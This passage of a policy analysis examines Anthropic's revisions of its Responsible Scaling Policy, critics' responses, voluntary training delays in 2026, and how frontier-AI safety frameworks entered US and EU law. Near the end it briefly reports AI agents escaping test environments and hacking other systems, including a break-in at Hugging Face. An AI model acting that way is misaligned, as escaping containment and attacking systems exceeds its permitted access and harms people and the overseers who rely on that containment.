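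| Tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | Treat the model as if it had | Discuss the question in a public report |
| Model helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Model helps expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use; stronger security recommended to the industry |
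| Model can replace an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misalignment are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | A list of safety projects; security against states recommended to the industry |
| Competitors take fewer precautions | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations |

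Anthropic had opened version 2.2 by calling the RSP a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that sentence and the steps that implemented it. It also dropped its promises to rehearse a pause in training and to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

Anthropic recommended to the industry that a developer whose models dramatically speed up research should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. The developer's internal controls should restrain even its chief executive. Anthropic thought that third parties should ultimately decide whether such arguments were good enough, but it wrote of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

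Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

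Both delays depend on facts about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information. Version 3.0 removes the duty to wait when Anthropic is in doubt about competitors, whereas under version 2.2 doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund similarly write that the old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

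Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without explanation, though version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks only as a danger to keep under review.

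The new policy also added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must estimate the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the benefits justify it. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

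If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models are dangerous too, its report has to compare Anthropic with those companies and describe what it has done to promote regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report, which gives the trust a veto it lacks over changes to the policy itself.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion. They can publish anything except confidential details, but they can't stop a release.

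### Later versions and first results

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

The most useful change for outsiders came in version 3.2, also in April, which let the trust request an outside review at any time and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. To meet it, a model now had to be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

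Version 3.4 had mixed effects on transparency. It required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed staff access to the full report. Anthropic had originally promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version hid too much. It now promised to show the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with a few redactions to other staff. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the change.

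Early results for the Roadmap were good. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security measures. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic's record of past goals, records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined, and in February the company had said it was only moderately confident of reaching it. Anthropic had therefore finished some difficult safety work without promising to stop training if it failed. But it had chosen goals that it thought achievable, and it judged the results itself.

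### The reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave

Anthropic published its reasons on the day of the change, and Karnofsky published a longer personal account. Neither is neutral, since the change freed Anthropic from a promise that could have become extremely expensive, and Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, led the rewriting, and has family and professional ties to the company. He presented the new version mainly as a correction of design flaws. He did not think that current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he said he had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were poor.

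Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This had not worked in biology, where the evidence was ambiguous. Its models were in a grey zone because they passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

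This reason has the best evidence behind it. Claude Opus 4's result in the weapons-planning trial was below Anthropic's threshold, but the margin of error extended above it. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk. He thought he and METR had been wrong in 2023 to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for a public warning to be convincing. He expected that if Anthropic paused while it could prove neither safety nor danger, people would see the pause as a false alarm and rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

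The grey zone explains why thresholds failed to warn the public, but it is not enough to justify dropping the pause commitment. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to assume the worst when results were uncertain, and Anthropic had done so when it activated ASL-3. This rule became a problem because the next level of safeguards was much harder to reach.

Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited a report in which RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of model weights. RAND called the highest grade, SL5, "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

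The example is stricter than the minimum Anthropic had set itself. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one grade below the example, although Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that it might need more than that for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could protect the weights from states without pausing, possibly for years, because of the timing. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The obstacle was therefore the standard combined with the speed of development. The pause commitment was made for this situation, so the difficulty of meeting the standard is a reason to drop the commitment only if pausing while other developers continued would do more harm than good.

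Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he did not name them.

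The evidence on how rivals would have responded to a pause by Anthropic is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both revised their frameworks in 2025 to take competitors' behaviour into account, and several Chinese developers had no framework, so it is unlikely that everyone would have stopped with Anthropic. But no leading company had announced a long pause, so any claim about rivals' reactions was a prediction. Falling somewhat behind would also not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from doing useful safety research, and the company did not estimate how long a pause would have to last before it had that effect.

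Anthropic said that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had not gained meaningful traction at the US federal level. Outsiders can check this against the legislative record. Williams and Freund agreed that the problem was real but thought a company that believed only regulation could solve it should campaign harder for strong rules than Anthropic did. Anthropic is one of the few companies whose warnings politicians might notice, so it can't treat the lack of political will purely as an outside constraint.

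**Pressure on the tests.** Karnofsky's most troubling reason for removing the pause commitment was that it put great pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models had not reached the next capability thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, its own policy would require it to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. Karnofsky had felt the pressure himself, but he did not think it had led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

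Outsiders can't verify this, but it is more credible because it is uncomfortable for an employee to disclose. It also matches what critics expected in 2023, when Habryka predicted that companies would keep adjusting models until they passed. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the consequence so that a Risk Report could describe the danger honestly. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company make the decision. Version 3.0 moves only slightly in that direction. Karnofsky argued that outside review was still experimental and that suitable, independent reviewers were hard to find.

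He expected the prospect of embarrassment to replace the threat of a pause as people's motivation to meet the Roadmap, but admitted that he could not be sure.

### Dropping the promise or invoking the exception

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then became more positive. In their view, a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place in time could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it was going ahead.

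They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, whereas acknowledging high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway would cause much less trouble. Other companies might drop their own pause commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic could also have easily promised more, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releases above some level of capability.

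Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He thought a company can be right to abandon a promise and still deserve consequences for having made it, and he did not argue that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. In his view, only anger at broken commitments had ever enforced these policies. He regarded anything Anthropic now promised as a statement of intent, since it had shown that it would change its commitments when they became too burdensome.

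Mowshowitz also pointed out how far the exception had widened. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without similar protection, and if Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could cross a threshold first. Chris Painter of METR, in comments to TIME that Mowshowitz reproduced, worried that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted alarm.

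Anthropic could have kept version 2.2 until it needed the escape clause, then invoked it openly, publicly admitting the danger and pushing for regulation as the footnote required. This was arguably the more honest course, because Anthropic would have kept its commitment as written and explained its decision when the facts were known.

Karnofsky replied that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he had three objections. Staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around safeguards they probably couldn't put in place. Because of the grey zone, he expected the announcement to alarm nobody. Other companies would learn that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Williams and Freund added that the clause would tempt Anthropic to understate how much its own models contributed to the risk.

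Mowshowitz agreed with Karnofsky on timing. Since Anthropic was not going to keep the promise, he preferred that it say so in advance instead of changing the policy just before a release. That seems right, but it is not an argument against the footnote's conditions. Anthropic could have announced the change early and still promised that if it went ahead without adequate safeguards, it would say so publicly at the time. Version 3.0 keeps part of this in the Risk Reports, which must acknowledge significant risks and describe the company's advocacy, but the reports may appear months after the decision.

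### The threshold statement of November 2026

The kind of case that had worried Karnofsky soon arose under the new policy. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The disclosure appeared in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

By then, version 3.4 defined the threshold in two ways. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also meet it if the company observed or expected AI progress at double both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before such help. Under this second definition, the automation of research also had to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend had to point towards further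 acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making roughly two normal years' progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate would mean achieving roughly that gain in one year.

Anthropic relied on the second definition. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares successive versions of the filing, the company based its decision on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 26 October the company had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it at least once. According to a 9 November report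 on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the model itself had probably not met the threshold.

Outside evidence suggests that the company was close to the threshold for months. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders cannot properly check the November decision because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, saying they could help competitors.

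Under version 2.2, a model that caused "dramatic acceleration" would have needed at least ASL-4 security. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop, invoke the escape clause or amend the policy. The old rule might not have applied yet, since it concerned what a particular model could do and Anthropic said its current models were not the basis for the decision. But the rule also required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, and showing otherwise would have been difficult with a measured factor of 1.97.

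Under version 3.4, the threshold called for five things:

- ambitious research on security;
- complete logs of critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats from staff and from AI systems;
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies;
- internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than the bug bounty does;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

None of this work required Anthropic to slow down, and the company had already begun or finished some of it. The two promises in the appendix could still require a slowdown, but only if Anthropic concluded that it had a clear lead or that all its closest rivals had strong safeguards. According to the filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

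The statement gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission does not force it to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it. Another possible explanation is that companies selling shares can face legal claims if they hide important risks from investors. METR also thought the public version of the August report had understated the acceleration, so removing the pause had not removed every reason to play down the results.

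### The delays of 2026

By the end of November 2026, two leading companies had delayed some of their work without any law requiring it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training resumed without live internet access.

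On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. That pause had no fixed end date, and ending it depended on better filters against misuse.

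The training delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and better methods can make up for much of a late start. The estimate comes from a model and is only approximate, but it also suggests that the delay did little to weaken Anthropic's position against rivals.

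These delays contradict the claim that no company will ever pause alone. OpenAI stopped its most important training for eleven days and Anthropic postponed its own for weeks, apparently without waiting for competitors to do the same. Karnofsky made a narrower claim. He did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly, alone, because a policy of this kind required it to. Nothing in 2026 refutes that. The delays lasted weeks, while protecting weights against states might take years. OpenAI was reacting to a containment failure in September, and Anthropic's policy left its leaders free to choose whether to wait.

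Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause during which other research continued does not meet that condition. The pause in releases could become a better test if it lasts, because Anthropic sells access to its models and gives up revenue when it holds back a new one.

A joint slowdown would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but it carries a legal risk that a company acting alone largely avoids. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei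 had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may agree to.

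## What passed from voluntary policies into law

No law required the delays of 2026. In 2023, the designers of if-then commitments had hoped that practices tested by companies would become regulation. Five legal instruments show how far this happened: a 2023 US executive order, California's bills SB 1047 and SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and New York's RAISE Act.

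A law could require a company to publish a frontier safety framework, or to follow the one it has published. It could also set the capability thresholds, specify the safeguards, or make the company stop when those safeguards are missing.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Publish a framework | Follow it | Danger threshold fixed in law | Safeguards named in law | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
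| US executive order (October 2023) | Revoked January 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No, only a general standard of "unreasonable risk" | Cybersecurity and the ability to shut a model down | Yes, no release at unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | A summary where necessary; the full text goes to the regulator | Yes, for companies that sign the code | No, each company sets its own | Some security measures, with alternatives allowed | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable |
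| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

All five use computing power to help decide which models or developers they cover, but the computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. None of them sets a capability threshold like those in the frameworks.

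### The executive order

When the White House announced the first voluntary commitments in July 2023, it also promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) annotated the announcement with colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Paul Scharre wrote that the commitments had to lead to binding regulation. Michael Depp thought going beyond nonbinding statements would take an act of Congress.

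President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-teaming. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

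The order therefore made part of one White House commitment, the promise to share information with the government, compulsory. A company whose red team found that a model could help with biological weapons had to tell the government but could still release the model. The order did not require a framework, and only Anthropic had published one by then.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

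### SB 1047 and the companies

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have gone much further. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and addressed "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage.

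Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and follow the protocol as written. It would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. It would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

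The protocol looked much like a responsible scaling policy. The important difference was that the developer had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. A court could have found that a company followed its protocol exactly and still broke the law because the protocol was too weak. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains such a duty.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies for bad outcomes instead of enforcing detailed requirements before any harm occurred, and to treat the quality of a company's protocol as one factor in deciding whether it had been careless. In August, Wiener accepted several changes, including dropping a proposed new agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue before harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits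 now likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He compared the bill's protocols to the frameworks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had, and pointed out that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta was particularly concerned about the bill's effect on developers who release their weights. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Of the three companies that already had frameworks, one cautiously supported a law that would have made such frameworks binding, and two opposed it. A company can reasonably object to a particular bill while sincerely following its own policy, so these positions alone do not show whether the companies made their pledges to prevent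 legislation.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

Oliver Habryka later used SB 1047 as evidence against if-then commitments. In the discussion below Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that the bill was the closest anyone had come to strong regulation of frontier AI, and that it worked through liability and did not depend on capability evaluations. That is mostly right. The protocol had to describe tests, but a developer could have been liable regardless of the results. But because the bill failed, it is weak evidence that a more direct approach would have succeeded.

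### What the EU code forbids

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) published the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025.

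Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, although the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Other companies must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Each signatory must write a framework structured much like the company policies. The framework divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards the model would need at each tier. At least one tier must lie above the model's current abilities, and the company must estimate when the model will reach the next tier. The framework must also include a safety margin, which resembles the buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy but also allows for users who get around safeguards.

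Under Measure 4.2 of the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market or restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted Measure 4.2 in response and asked how it differed from regulation that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments. The measure does require a company to stop under certain circumstances. It differs from what Karnofsky had in mind because the company decides whether those circumstances exist.

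Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the code, the company has already defined the risk tier this falls into, chosen that tier's safeguards and set the safety margin. It can describe the remaining risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a number. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable, Measure 4.2 lets it go ahead. The code only partly resolves Simeon Campos's 2023 objection that companies never stated how much risk they would tolerate. A company must describe and justify its criteria, but nobody sets a common limit.

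Several other rules make it harder to use this freedom badly:

- The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its full framework within five business days of approving it.
- By the time it releases a model, it must also send a report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If it is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.
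- The report must include test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- The framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the company must log every change with its reasons.

A company therefore could not quietly adopt far looser criteria than its rivals. But the code defines "best practice" as what providers accept as best, so if the leading companies all dropped a practice, this part of the standard could weaken. As an allowance for competition, the code also exempts models from its security commitment if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

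Measure 4.2 is also hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. Under that policy, Anthropic can acknowledge significant risk in a published Risk Report and still go ahead because the benefits justify it or because competitors' models are dangerous too. The code has no exception for either reason. Anthropic could argue that the risk "stemming from" its own model is small if similar models already exist, or write criteria under which the risk counts as acceptable. But a public report describing the risk as unacceptable would be strong evidence against a signatory that released the model in Europe.

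### What the Commission can do

The Commission can overrule a company, although normally only after a release. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, require safeguards if it finds serious and substantiated grounds for concern, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

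No outside body had such powers under the voluntary promises, and this matters more than the wording of Measure 4.2. The powers also cover companies that made no promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with five companies' frameworks and lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Act also applies to any of these Chinese developers that offers a sufficiently advanced model in Europe.

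The Commission may not have enough people to use its powers well. When the chairs and vice-chairs published the chapter, they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years.

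The Act's first serious test may be close. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act does exclude research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, even though the code's signatories promise to manage risks during development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a company's most capable model while only the company has access to it.

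### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the official digest published by CalMatters, such a company must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use. The company decides what to promise on each subject.

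The law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the policies it drew on. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe required much greater harm.

SB 53 also addresses some of the failures that went unpunished under voluntary commitments. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, so Google would break the law if it again published a report weeks late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the report must cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and any role outside evaluators played. Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments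 of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. A company may still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

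Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's view that the law could be a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. Disclosure helps if someone acts on it, but while SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company that lies or breaks its own rules, it doesn't allow a suit against one that truthfully reports a dangerous model and weak rules.

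On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). SB 53 would not easily support that allegation, because it sets no standard for how good safeguards must be. A claim under it would have to show that OpenAI had departed from its own framework, failed to report something or misled the public.

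### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. The amendments dropped the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

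Both state laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Twice, a state legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models considered too dangerous, but neither ban took effect. The requirements that survived, to publish a framework and follow it, were things the leading companies said they already did. Karnofsky had found in policy discussions that it was much easier to get support for requiring what developers already do than for requiring something new.

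### Evidence of influence

A law may resemble an earlier company policy because legislators copied it, because both drew on the same ideas, or because any sensible rule would look similar. The evidence of direct influence is strongest for SB 53. In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing voluntary safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislators therefore knew about the frameworks, saw them as a model, and used the uneven reporting as a reason to legislate.

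Most of the evidence that company policies shaped the EU code comes from people with a stake in the answer. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the code, it wrote that the code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its own RSP. In February 2026 it claimed more cautiously that the principles behind voluntary standards had "helped to inform" the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Williams and Freund call company frameworks a foundation for all three. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, so ideas could pass easily between the two groups. Coincidence is also a poor explanation for how closely the code's tiers, safety margins and matching safeguards resemble company policies.

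The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice cites articles of the AI Act as the legal basis for its commitments. The Act already required companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so companies' voluntary frameworks mainly influenced how the code told them to do it. On the day the White House announced the first voluntary commitments, it also said it was working on the executive order, which suggests that the two were part of one plan from the beginning.

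Habryka and Karnofsky drew opposite conclusions from this record. Habryka saw almost no progress on if-then commitments in law and thought the EU Act was closer to direct regulation, because it imposes duties on every frontier developer at once. Karnofsky answered in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had prepared the way for much of what had passed. Karnofsky has the better case on the EU, since the code requires safeguards that depend on the tier a model has reached, but Habryka is more persuasive on the United States, where no law in force specifies what must happen when a model reaches a threshold.

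It is harder to say how much law would exist without the voluntary policies. Legislators often require companies in other dangerous industries to write safety plans, so they might have required something similar of AI companies anyway. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The frameworks probably made these first laws quicker to write and easier for companies to accept, but no US legislature enacted the part that would have burdened companies most.

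### Enforcing a policy that the company writes

A legal duty to follow one's own framework makes each promise more credible but also riskier to make. Before 2026, an American company that broke its framework risked embarrassment, but now it can also be breaking the law. For example, a company might doubt that it would keep a promise to stop training if it cannot protect its model weights from foreign governments. It could remove the legal risk by deleting the promise or changing "will" to "may". SaferAI's graders gave more credit for firm wording, but a law like SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid it.

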